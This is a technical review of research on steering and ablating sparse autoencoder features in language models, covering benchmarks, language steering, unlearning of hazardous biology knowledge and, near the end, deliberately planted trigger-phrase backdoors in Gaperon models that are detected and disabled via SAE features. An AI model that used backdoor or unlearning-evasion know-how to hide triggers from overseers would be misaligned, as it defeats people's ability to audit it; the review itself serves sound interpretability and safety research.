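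The main SAE results come from adding the feature's direction. When Wu and colleagues clamped the features instead, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088. The drop is puzzling because the two edits are the same wherever the feature is inactive. Lowering active features does not explain it, since a version of clamping that only raised features scored 0.090. The choice of strengths may have contributed, because half of the factors tried for clamping were above 5, leaving fewer moderate ones. The researchers also noticed that small and large clamps had similar effects, which they call odd. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for clamping, so these figures are a weak reason to prefer addition.

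### A reply that relabelled the features

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs, and that features steer much better when researchers select and label them using real labelled data. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, and used the posters' own tags, such as "baseball", as candidate labels.

To match features to tags, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which each feature was active. If the share passed a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. They then scored each pairing of a feature and a tag by a version of the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

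$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A general sports feature would have high recall for "baseball" because it would catch most baseball posts, but low precision because it also responds to football. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted the score to make rare and common tags comparable, and ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts. They also dropped features with a low output score, a measure from Arad et al. of how well a feature promotes matching words in the output. They kept the 50 best matches from the remaining pairs.

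They clamped these features in layers 17 and 32 of the larger Gemma model and scored the responses as AxBench does. They had tuned the method on layer 32 with seven of the forums, so layer 17 was a fair test of whether it generalised. On several forums, feature steering came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA, which was about 0.6 on this model, compared with less than 0.2 for the SAEs. It still scored lower than prompting.

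The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because the LoRA figure comes from the original AxBench concepts. A tag like "baseball" is easier to write about than many Neuronpedia descriptions, and the prompting score also rose with the new labels. LoRA might have improved if the researchers had trained it on the same tags.

The concept rating alone provides better evidence. The gap between feature steering and prompting on this rating mostly closed with the new labels, but it remained for random features with Neuronpedia labels. A feature with a good label can therefore put its concept into the text about as well as a prompt can, so most of prompting's remaining advantage is that its text is more fluent and follows the request more closely.

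Better labels explain only part of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the selected features steered better than randomly chosen ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels, so selection helped too. The choice of steering strength probably mattered less than the reply suggests. The reply describes AxBench as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept. The reply did use more data to choose the strength, with 20 instructions per feature instead of 10.

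Selecting features only by their correlation with tags, without the output score, reduced steering performance only modestly. This is the most surprising result, because features that correlate with a tag need not have the corresponding effect when clamped, yet these mostly did.

Choosing features by detection helped in this study but not at all in AxBench, perhaps because the two set different tasks. Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for each of 500 given concepts, however badly the dictionary covered it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could search all pairs of features and tags and keep only the best. Their result shows that some features both track a concept and produce it, and that labelled data can be used to find them. AxBench is the better guide for someone who starts with a particular concept and hopes that a feature exists for it.

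Successful steering rules out some mistakes in labeling a feature, such as a label that fits only one collection of texts. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that it also confirms the feature's true label, but the model may still use the feature for something else. They call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for controlling models in practice.

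They also found responses that fitted the label but received a concept rating of 0, so some of the zeros in AxBench may be the judge's mistakes. In a small trial, students tended to be more generous than the judge on some ratings, though the trial showed no clear bias towards any steering method.

### Steering the output language

It is much easier to judge whether a response is in French than whether it expresses a vague concept. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) used features for German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese to change the language that three models wrote in. The models were the base versions of both sizes of Gemma 2 and of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

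To find the features, the researchers ran 1,000 sentences in six languages, the five targets and English, through each model. They scored each feature by its typical activation in one language minus its average in the others. They used this difference as the steering strength, so steering added about as much as the feature normally contributes to text in that language. This is a much smaller change than clamping a feature to ten times its maximum.

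In the translation task, the models had to translate English sentences, and only the steering indicated the target language. The researchers compared this with naming the language in the prompt and with an older method that sets individual neurons associated with a language. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The results in the table are averages over the three models and five languages.

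| Method | Output in the target language | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 96.7% | 32.1 |
| SAE feature | 92.6% | 11.8 |
| Language neurons | 25.1% | 5.9 |

The features were nearly as good as prompting at choosing the language, but their BLEU score was little more than a third as high. Zwirner and colleagues found in individual outputs that the translations were largely correct, but the steered models then kept writing. In one case, Llama translated a sentence into French and followed it with a long string of 2s. Steering the language therefore damaged something else, perhaps the model's ability to stop when it had finished. The researchers also tried several features in every layer and reported the one that did best on the translation task itself, so the results somewhat overstate how well steering works.

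Prompting no longer performed best when Llama was given a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. The researchers used 100 questions for each language, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Result | Steering | Prompting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in German | 38% | 36% | 84% |
| Answered in Spanish | 80% | 29% | 95% |
| Answered in Chinese | 82% | 20% | 96% |
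| Correct and in German | 27% | 27% | 60% |
| Correct and in Spanish | 44% | 18% | 64% |
| Correct and in Chinese | 46% | 13% | 55% |

Steering mainly increased the number of answers in the right language. Among those answers, 55–71% were correct with steering and 62–75% with prompting, so steering may have reduced accuracy slightly. Zwirner and colleagues attribute the weak prompting results to long prompts and an unusual task. The choice of model probably contributed too, because they used a base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions, whereas AxBench used models that are. Prompting competes much better with steering on instruction-trained models, which are the kind most people use.

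The gentle strength also seems to have been close to the minimum that works. Halving it sharply reduced both language accuracy and BLEU, while raising it by half improved accuracy substantially and BLEU slightly. An edit of roughly natural size can therefore be enough to change the output language, at least for a feature chosen because it steers well. The researchers do not report whether ablating the French feature would make a model writing in French switch to another language, and they leave the suppression of language features to future work.

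### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

If steering depends on good labels, we might expect SAEs whose features are more interpretable to steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs on the two Gemma models and Qwen 2.5 3B. For each model, they trained one SAE for each combination of five designs and six sparsity levels, which ranged from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

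They had a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it, and they used the accuracy of those predictions to measure the feature's interpretability. For steering, they tested 100 features per SAE with AxBench's scoring method.

They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of SAEs. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

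Tau was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. Interpretability therefore predicted steering performance better than chance, but not reliably. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54, and disappeared among those with more than 500 active features per token. Each of these groups contained only 15 SAEs, so the differences between them are uncertain.

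Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best. They amplified each feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changed, in either direction. Many features barely changed it. The measure is crude because it misses features that replace one likely token with another equally likely one, but it worked well as a filter.

| Model | All features | Selected by output score | Selected by change in confidence |
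|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but this is the difference between two percentage gains over the unselected features. The new method improved steering by 41%, 37% and 13% on the three models when compared directly with the output score. The researchers also tested several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best group, which would raise the selected scores somewhat even if the filter were uninformative.

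After this selection, the relationship with interpretability nearly vanished, with tau falling to 0.08, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They conclude that interpretability and usefulness for steering diverge most among the features that matter for control. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because they compared the steering of a few selected features with an interpretability score for the whole SAE. An SAE could have many obscure features and a few clear ones that steer well. Testing whether clear features steer better than obscure ones would require comparing individual features.

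### Scoring the removal of a concept

All of these steering scores are higher when steering introduces a target concept or language into the text, so they test whether a feature is sufficient to produce that output, not whether it is necessary.

AxBench could not show which features are necessary, even if researchers ablated every feature in the benchmark. Its requests are mostly unrelated to the concepts, so the relevant feature is usually inactive. A response generated with that feature ablated would get a concept rating of 0 and a combined score of 0, whether the model depends on the feature elsewhere or never uses it.

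A test of concept removal would need requests that normally lead the model to write about the concept, and a judge that rewards its absence. Ratings for fluency and instruction-following would matter as much as before, because a model that writes nonsense also avoids the concept. The test should also score ablation and negative clamping separately.

SAEs may compare better with other methods on tasks of this kind. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 case study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs offered the best trade-off among the available methods for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) in its code.

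## Experiments that remove features

Several studies since 2024 have removed features on prompts where they are active. In some, setting a feature to zero made no visible difference, but in others, setting a handful to zero destroyed most of the model's ability to do a task.

### Name features in GPT-2

One of the weak results comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. The task, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small is very reliable at this task, and earlier researchers had identified which of its attention heads contribute most to its predictions.

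Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a small SAE with 1,024 features on layer 9 residual stream activations at the last token of 2,000 of these sentences. Each of the 16 names had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the answer (mean activation 30 to 52) and nearly inactive when it was the repeated name. Munigety then ablated the ten most selective features one at a time. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by 0.67 on average on sentences where the feature's name was the answer, and hardly changed on other sentences.

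This is a real effect, but it is too small to change the answer on a typical sentence. Before any ablation, the average logit difference was 3.71. Raising $e$ to that power gives the odds, so the model favoured the right name by about 41 to 1. After the ablation the odds were

$$e^{3.71 - 0.67} \approx 21,$$

or 21 to 1. The ablation halved the odds and the model still picked the right name. Changing the answer on an average sentence would take a drop more than five times as large.

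Munigety also ablated the features jointly, adding more of them at each step.

| Features ablated | Mean logit difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety's conclusion that the network has redundant pathways for the task may be true, but the joint ablation is weak evidence for it, because the ablated features belong to different names. On a sentence whose answer is "Mary", the features for Tom, Carol and Sid are nearly inactive, so ablating them removes almost nothing. The ten most selective features cover ten of the 16 names. If each name is the answer equally often and each ablation matters only on its own name's sentences, the expected drop is $0.67 \times 10/16 \approx 0.42$. The measured drop was 0.39, about what the single ablations predict. A test of redundancy would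 ablate several features for the same name.

There are other reasons to expect a small effect. The 15 name features account for only 31% of the variance of the activations at that position, while the full SAE accounts for 99.7%, so much of what the model uses there could lie outside those features. The edit also changed only the last token, so attention heads in later layers could still read the name from its original place in the sentence. Later parts of the network may also compensate in other ways.

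The size of the effect also depended on the wording. When Munigety rewrote the sentences in the form "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a book to", the features were nearly as active as before, but the average drop from ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. (The figure for the original wording ranges from 0.67 to 0.89 across the paper's tests.) For the Sid feature, the drop went from 0.85 to 0.08. Checking only that the feature still responded to the name would not have revealed that removing it now did almost nothing.

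### Clamping biology features to zero and below

The best-known case of an ablation with no effect comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They first tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. The filter was imperfect, since the model also answered 39 of those 172 correctly in every order without seeing the question.

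For their case study, the researchers used a layer-9 feature that responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its highest activation on the biology questions was 10.88. They picked a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. On this question, the feature was active mainly in the text of the correct option. They clamped the feature at values from 0 down to −200, only on the tokens where it was active.

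| Clamped value | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | No noticeable change, with the correct answer still above 99% |
| 0 to −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | Probability begins to move from the correct answer to one wrong answer |
| −18 to −20 | The wrong answer rises above 99% |
| Beyond −20 | The answer stays wrong, while loss on ordinary text grows by orders of magnitude from a very low level |

Setting the feature to zero had no effect, while a large enough negative clamp reversed the answer. Part of this difference must come from the size of the edit, since even on a token where the feature is at its maximum, a clamp at −20 moves the activation vector nearly three times as far as ablation does. But an effect proportional to size may not fully explain the difference. The logit of the correct answer, like its probability, began to fall only between −10 and −15, which looks more like a threshold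 than a straight line.

The negative clamp made the model certain of a wrong answer, whereas a model that had lost the relevant fact should spread its answers across the options. Farrell and colleagues found that the clamped model answered wrongly in 19 of the 24 possible orderings of the options. With other features and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24. They note that destroying knowledge differs from replacing it with something false, and that it is unclear which their method does.

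The researchers conclude that ablating features is ineffective for unlearning and that negative values are necessary. They base this claim on the case study, which is narrow evidence. A model that knows why antibiotic resistance spreads presumably represents the topic with more than one feature, so ablating a single feature is a weak test of ablation. In the experiments with 10, 20 and 50 features, the researchers used negative clamps.

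In those larger experiments, on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, clamping removed about as much knowledge as RMU, an existing method that fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on dangerous text. Clamping damaged answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but increased the loss on ordinary web text less.

Farrell and colleagues also tested whether it matters which features are clamped. They intervened when the biology features were active, but clamped randomly chosen features instead. In Gemma 2, this removed much less knowledge than clamping the biology features. In the older Gemma 2B, the model in the bat example, it worked just as well. In that model, at least, a large change to the activations at the right moment may be enough to spoil an answer, whatever the clamped feature represents.

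### Clamping only on relevant inputs

In this method, any activation of a biology feature triggers the clamp, but these features sometimes activate on harmless text. Two papers from 2025 describe attempts to reduce the damage by being more selective about when to intervene.

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) decide whether to intervene on an input by measuring the share of its tokens on which at least one selected feature is active. If this share is higher than for 95% of ordinary Wikipedia text, they clamp all the selected features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise they leave the model unchanged. They tested this on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using only multiple-choice questions that the unmodified model answered correctly in every order of the answer options. The unmodified model therefore scores 100%, while guessing would give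 about 25%.

| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | Accuracy on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping wherever a feature is active | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Clamping only on inputs classed as relevant | 29.6% | 99.3% |

Each row shows the setting that removed the most biology knowledge while keeping at least 99% of the accuracy on unrelated questions. By this measure, the conditional clamp did much better than both older methods. It also acts on more tokens within a relevant input, including those where the biology features are at zero and ablation would change nothing. The better result could come from leaving harmless inputs unchanged, from acting on more tokens in harmful ones, or from the different way Muhamed and colleagues chose their features.

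Their argument for choosing features is itself about ablation. They assume that the output shifts by a fixed amount $u_j$ for each unit of feature $j$'s activation, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected change in the output distribution from setting the feature to zero, measured as a KL divergence, is then

$$\frac{\|u_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f_j(x)^2\big].$$

So features with large squared activations should matter most when ablated, provided that $u_j$ is similar across features. The assumption covers activations between zero and the feature's natural value, but the method then clamps the features far below zero. If the formula held that far, the effect would grow with the square of the distance, so an edit three times as large would change the output nine times as much.

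Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, used the base version of the same model. They selected features that are common in text about dangerous biology and rare in text about safe biology. Their first method, Clamp Prime, sets five such features to −300 when they exceed a small threshold. When any of ten such features is active, their second method, Refusal Clamp, instead sets a feature labeled as related to refusal to −500. The scores below are for all the questions, so they are not comparable with those in the previous table.

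| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Refusal Clamp, which edits no biology feature, brought the model closest to guessing. A push of that size more likely disrupted whatever the model was doing than made it refuse, because a negative clamp pushes away from refusal if the feature's label is right. When Khoriaty and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge by appending adversarial text to the questions, both the clamped model and the RMU model answered with gibberish.

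These results are useful to anyone who wants a model to fail on dangerous questions, but they provide little evidence about whether the model needs its biology features, because none of the successful edits simply sets a feature to zero. There is one small exception. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Ablation for Unlearning*, a course project, reports that ablating a single Harry Potter feature in the last layer of Gemma 2 made the model markedly worse at questions about the books. Almost no network follows the last layer, so the feature probably raises the logits of names like "Hermione" directly. Ablating it may stop the model from writing the names without removing the information about them in earlier layers.

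### A few strong ablations among many weak ones

Most of the studies here report on selected features. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, better show how ablation effects vary between features because they tested a whole list in the same way. They looked for features that are regularly active at key positions in translation prompts across English, Chinese and Japanese, and found 22 in each of two models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 billion. They set each feature to zero at the last token of the prompt, let the model translate 862 new examples, and scored the translations with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. The unmodified models scored between 63 and 78, depending on the languages.

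In Gemma 2, ablating 18 of the 22 features changed the score by less than 1.4 points in each of the four language settings, and often raised it. Ablating a feature in layer 10 lowered the score by up to 5.9 points. Ablating three features in the last two layers lowered it by 1.4 to 12 points in three settings but raised it in the fourth, Chinese-to-English translation. A feature's activity during translation was therefore a poor sign that the model needed it to translate.

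A much stronger case came from Gemma 3, where setting one layer-12 feature to zero lowered scores by 10.5 to 19.7 points across all four settings. Nguyen and colleagues do not highlight this feature because they were looking for one that improves translations when amplified and harms them when ablated, and amplifying this one did not improve them. It is still the most striking of the 44 on the narrower question of whether the model needs a feature. The edit changed only this feature, at a single token that came before the translation.

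### Ablations that break in-context tasks

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found larger effects still by ablating small groups of features on tasks that a model has to learn from its prompt. They used Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and edited the residual stream after layer 12. There were four tasks:

- In copying, a random string of words appears with a target word after it. When the string appears again, the model must repeat the target.
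- In labelling, the prompt pairs trigger words with arbitrary labels. The model must find the triggers among irrelevant words and give the right label.
- In rule completion, the prompt introduces invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model must apply them to a new individual.
- In word translation, the prompt gives a few pairs, such as "chair" and "Stuhl", and then a new word.

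To find features tied to the task rather than its particular words, the researchers kept only those that were active at the last token on at least 90% of all examples and similarly reliable within nearly all of 1,000 prompt families. This left between 4 and 78 features per task. They then set all of a task's features to zero together at the last token and added the reconstruction error back.

The researchers repeated each experiment with three kinds of SAE. A ReLU SAE is the kind described at the start of this report. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active features at each token, and a Matryoshka SAE learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The table gives the accuracy that remained after each ablation, with the number of ablated features in brackets. Accuracy was 100% before each ablation because the researchers used only examples that the model already answered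 correctly.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Labelling | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Rule completion | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Word translation | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

The controls are unusually good. For each group, Hoang and colleagues also ablated 20 random groups of the same size, whose features were active about as often and as strongly. Accuracy after these ablations averaged between 92.1% and 98.7%. On the labelling task, ablating nine chosen TopK features left 18.4% of answers correct, while ablating nine matched random features left 93.6% correct. The general damage from removing any nine active features cannot explain the gap.

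Unlike most SAE features, the selected ones are active nearly every time at this position, so setting them all to zero creates a combination that rarely if ever occurs in the model's normal operation. But much the same is true of the random groups, and zeroing those lowers the score by only a few points, so an unusual combination of zeros is not enough to cause the larger drop.

It is less clear what the model lost. A feature that is active at the last token of every labelling prompt, whatever the label, might carry the result of the search for trigger words, or something simpler, such as the fact that the next token should be a label. Hoang and colleagues score the first token of the answer, so a model that wrote a line break would be marked wrong just like one that chose the wrong label. Checking which wrong tokens the ablated model produces would help show whether it can no longer work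 out the label or no longer answers in the expected format.

Removing the ReLU features has the weakest effect in every row, although the ReLU groups are the largest in three of the four. On the copying task, removing five ReLU features left 95.7% of answers correct, while removing five TopK features from the same layer of the same model left 65.1% correct. Someone with only the ReLU dictionary might have concluded that the model barely relies on any small set of features for copying. The difference could arise because the ReLU dictionary spreads the same content over more features, or because removing its five features changes the activation less.

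The study also has something to add about steering. The researchers ablated single features on many prompts and recorded how all the logits changed each time. They then measured how well these changes agree, using the average similarity between pairs,

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k,$$

where $v_i$ is the change on prompt $i$, scaled to length one. A feature that always promotes the same tokens scores close to 1. Few features came near this, and those from the in-context tasks were mostly diffuse, which makes sense because the right answer differs from prompt to prompt. Such a feature can be important for a task and still be useless for steering towards any particular output. That is the reverse of the usual pattern, in which a feature steers well and its removal does little.

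### Removing a language

The language-steering experiments described earlier did not show whether removing a language feature would stop a model from using that language. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, come closer to an answer. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for features that were active on every one of 100 sentences in a language, then discarded those that were also active on strings of random tokens. This removed nearly all of the features, leaving fewer than five per language. In most languages, one of these was much more active than the rest.

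In one experiment, researchers removed the top two features for a language, one layer at a time, and measured the model's loss in predicting text. Loss rose substantially on text in that language and hardly at all on text in other languages. The increase was generally larger when the removed features were in later layers. For English, however, removing the features barely changed the loss in most layers.

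Wong and colleagues suggest that in a model trained largely on English, the language is mixed up with general concepts and spread over many features. It may also matter that the top English feature was barely active even on English text, so there was little to remove.

The edit in this experiment is not ablation in the sense used here. Wong and colleagues project out the feature's direction:

$$x' = x - (d_j \cdot x)\, d_j.$$

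Writing $x$ as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error shows what this takes away:

$$d_j \cdot x = f_j(x) + d_j \cdot \Big(b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i(x)\, d_i + e\Big).$$

Setting a feature to zero removes only that feature's own contribution. Projection also removes whatever the bias, the other features and the reconstruction error contribute along the same direction. Suppose a German feature is active at 4 and everything else adds 3 along its direction. Ablation moves the vector by 4 and projection moves it by 7. On a token where the feature is off but everything else still adds 3, ablation does nothing and projection moves the vector by 3. The rise in loss after projection shows that the model depends on these directions for each language. It is unknown how much the loss would have risen if the researchers had only zeroed the features.

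*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's production of French but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU score intact. The abstract describes the edit as "Ablating (suppressing)", which could mean either setting the feature to zero or clamping it below zero. The biology results make this distinction important, so the French result should count as a successful ablation only if the feature was set to zero.

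Whichever edit it was, the result shows that a feature's apparent importance can depend on the test. The model would have seemed to lose its French if tested only on writing, but a comprehension test would have suggested that the feature did nothing. The loss that Wong and colleagues measured is closer to a writing test, because it depends on how well the model predicts the next word in the language. A multiple-choice question about biology is closer to a comprehension test, since the model only has to pick a letter, which may partly explain why zeroing a biology feature looked so ineffective.

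### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | Edit | Tokens edited | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 1 to 15 features set to zero | Last | Sentences with other names | Logit difference down 0.67 for one feature, and 98.4% still correct after 15 |
| Bat question, Gemma 2B | 1 feature set to zero | Those where it was active | The same feature at negative values | No noticeable change |
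| Translation, Gemma 2 and 3 | 1 feature set to zero | Last in the prompt | Features chosen the same way | Mostly small, but up to 19.7 points lost |
| In-context tasks, Gemma 2 | 4 to 78 features set to zero | Last | Matched random groups | 17.9% to 95.7% still correct |
| Languages, Llama 3.1 | 2 directions projected out at a layer | Apparently all | Text in other languages | Higher loss in the target language, except English |
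| French, Gemma 3 | 1 feature suppressed, by zero or a negative value | Unclear | Comprehension and general knowledge | French production suppressed |

The number of features removed does not predict the size of the effect. Zeroing 78 ReLU features harmed rule completion less than zeroing 20 Matryoshka features, and the largest loss in the translation study came from removing a single feature. Whether all the features are active on the same prompt seems to matter more. Every feature in the in-context groups was active on at least 90% of examples, whereas a typical sentence in the GPT-2 study involved about one of the 15 name features.

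Editing more tokens also does not guarantee a larger effect. The in-context and translation studies edited a single token, but it was the one from which the model produces its next word. The bat experiment edited the feature wherever it was active, mostly within one of the options, and setting it to zero still made no difference.

Removing a feature also tended to have a large effect when researchers measured something close to what the feature does, such as how well the model predicts a language after they remove a feature for that language. Removing language and translation features often had larger effects in late layers, although the strongest translation feature was in layer 12 and the in-context features came from the same depth in a smaller model.

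These patterns come mostly from comparing studies that differ in several ways, including the model, the SAE and the way of choosing features. The two studies with the most similar design, on names and on in-context tasks, also differ in how strongly the model preferred the correct answer before ablation. GPT-2 small preferred the right name by a wide margin. Hoang and colleagues kept every example that the model got right, however narrowly, and even random ablations changed a few per cent of the answers. A drop of 0.67 in the logit difference left the answer unchanged on most of the GPT-2 sentences, but it would change any answer that led by less. Reporting logit differences alongside accuracy, as the GPT-2 study does, would make the in-context results easier to compare with that study and with the ablations in Claude 3 Sonnet.

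Comparisons within a single study are safer than comparisons across studies. The matched random groups show that the choice of features matters on the in-context tasks, and the three dictionaries show that the choice of SAE matters too. In the bat question, only the clamped value changes, while the feature, the prompt and the edited tokens stay the same. But the answer could flip because the feature goes below zero or only because the change is large enough. Raising the feature by the same amount on the same question would show whether a change of that size is enough in either direction.

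## Studies that steer and ablate the same features

Most studies either steer features or ablate them, but a few from 2025 and 2026 used both edits on the same features or explained why they used only one. In some cases only steering worked, in others only ablation did, and in one case neither had any effect.

### A persona study that chose steering

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 represents who is speaking. They compared the model answering as its usual assistant, playing a persona such as an English teacher or a dog, and writing a story with characters. They looked for features in layers 9, 17 and 22 that were regularly active between turns or on the words "you" and "I". To find out what each feature does, they added its decoder direction at every token, scaled to 2 and −2 times the feature's peak activation.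 This gave 72 texts per feature, and a language model described how these differed from unsteered texts.

Danilov and colleagues give two reasons for not using ablation. The SAE may split a concept among several features, so the others still carry it after one is ablated. The model also attends to the same information at several tokens, so it can recover from one token what the researchers ablated at another. In a preliminary check, they found that ablating a single feature "rarely changed the behavior we knew it was tied to". They tried both edits and report the asymmetry directly, but they give no numbers and don't say how many features they ablated, at which tokens, or how they judged the result.

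Both reasons are plausible, but the study does not test them, and the difference in size between the edits may be enough to explain the result. Ablation moves the activation by at most the feature's peak, while this steering moved it by twice the peak. The edits differed even more in how many tokens they changed. One layer-9 feature, which makes the model write more immersively, as a character rather than as an assistant, is active on 1–3% of tokens. Ablating it leaves at least 97% of tokens unchanged, while steering edits all of them.

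At this strength, even random directions often had a visible effect. The researchers steered with 50 of them per layer, at lengths taken from the peak activations of real features. The consistency test required of real features was passed by 72% of the random directions in layer 9, 60% in layer 17 and 40% in layer 22. Most of the random effects had no clear theme, and none made a persona behave like the assistant, whereas several real features did. The more specific findings therefore hold up, but a consistent change in the text is weak evidence that a feature matters.

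Danilov and colleagues also tried weaker steering, at a quarter and a half of a typical peak activation, and measured how far the model's activations moved along a line from assistant to persona. Eleven features related to narrative moved them further than random SAE features did, by 1 to 3.7 standard deviations at the layer where each effect was largest. Measuring ablations the same way would show whether they have no effect or one too small to notice in the text.

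### Backdoors that switch the language

The fullest comparison is by Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*. They used Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers deliberately added harmless backdoors during training. One three-word phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German.

The researchers trained SAEs on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. For each SAE, they picked up to ten features whose activity best distinguished the end of the trigger phrase from ordinary text and translation requests. They then ran two tests on 100 English prompts:

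- For steering, they left out the trigger and added one feature's direction at a time, at 0.5 to 4 times its estimated maximum. They recorded how often the model switched to the target language.
- For ablation, they included the trigger, set all the chosen features to zero together and recorded how far the switching rate fell.

They ablated features without adding the reconstruction error back, and measured how far the rate of language switching fell from its level with the SAE's full reconstruction. The missing error therefore affected both rates. They counted an ablation only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the full reconstruction.

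The table shows the best results from two layers of each model. A JumpReLU SAE sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

| Model and SAE type | Target language | Best steering rate | Largest drop from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, JumpReLU | French | 98% | 5 points |
| 1 billion, JumpReLU | German | 24% | 86 points |
| 8 billion, JumpReLU | French | 95% | 79 points |
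| 8 billion, JumpReLU | German | 7% | 92 points |
| 8 billion, Matryoshka | French | 2% | 6 points |
| 8 billion, Matryoshka | German | 5% | 90 points |

For French in the smaller model, steering has a larger effect than ablation, as usual. For German, ablation has the larger effect in every row. However, the two figures in a row can come from different SAEs, and each is the best of many attempts.

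Results from a single SAE are easier to interpret. With one SAE on layer 15 of the larger model, steering produced French on 89% of prompts, and ablation cut the French trigger's success rate from 82% to 3%. Steering with the same SAE never produced German, although ablation cut the German trigger's success rate from 92% to zero. After the two ablations, 89% and 97% of continuations were in English, so the model seems to have returned to normal instead of breaking down.

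Antoun and colleagues suggest that German is hard to induce because it made up less than 1% of the training text. But when they trained SAEs on text without any triggers, they found a feature that steered the larger model into German on 93% of prompts. This counts against their explanation, since a single direction can evidently push the model into German. The features chosen from the other SAEs did not provide that direction.

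Another possible reason is that the same feature in the layer-15 SAE was the best detector of both the German and French triggers, so it cannot specify the language by itself. If the switch to German needs this feature together with something that indicates German, removing the feature will stop the switch, but adding it alone will not cause one.

The steering strength may also have been too low for some features. The researchers scaled it by each feature's maximum activation on prompts without a trigger. The features that best detect the trigger, responding to almost nothing else, have low maximums on such prompts, so steering them at even four times that maximum could have changed the model's activations only slightly.

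The choice of SAE could even reverse the asymmetry for the same model, layer and behaviour. In layer 8 of the smaller model, SAEs trained on the ordinary data mix gave the 98% steering rate for French and ablation drops of up to 5 points. An SAE trained on data with more triggered examples gave a steering rate of at most 4% but an ablation drop of at least 80 points.

In some cases where only steering seemed to work, ablation may not have been tested. Among the SAEs trained without triggers, those that steered best were in layer 15 of the larger model. Their reconstructions alone cut the French trigger's success to 16% and the German trigger's to zero, so the researchers could not test ablation on them. In layer 26, some reconstructions left the triggers working, and ablation then lowered the rate of French from 75% to 39% and the rate of German from 92% to 39%. Reconstruction may also have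 disrupted the triggers for some of the best steering SAEs in the table.

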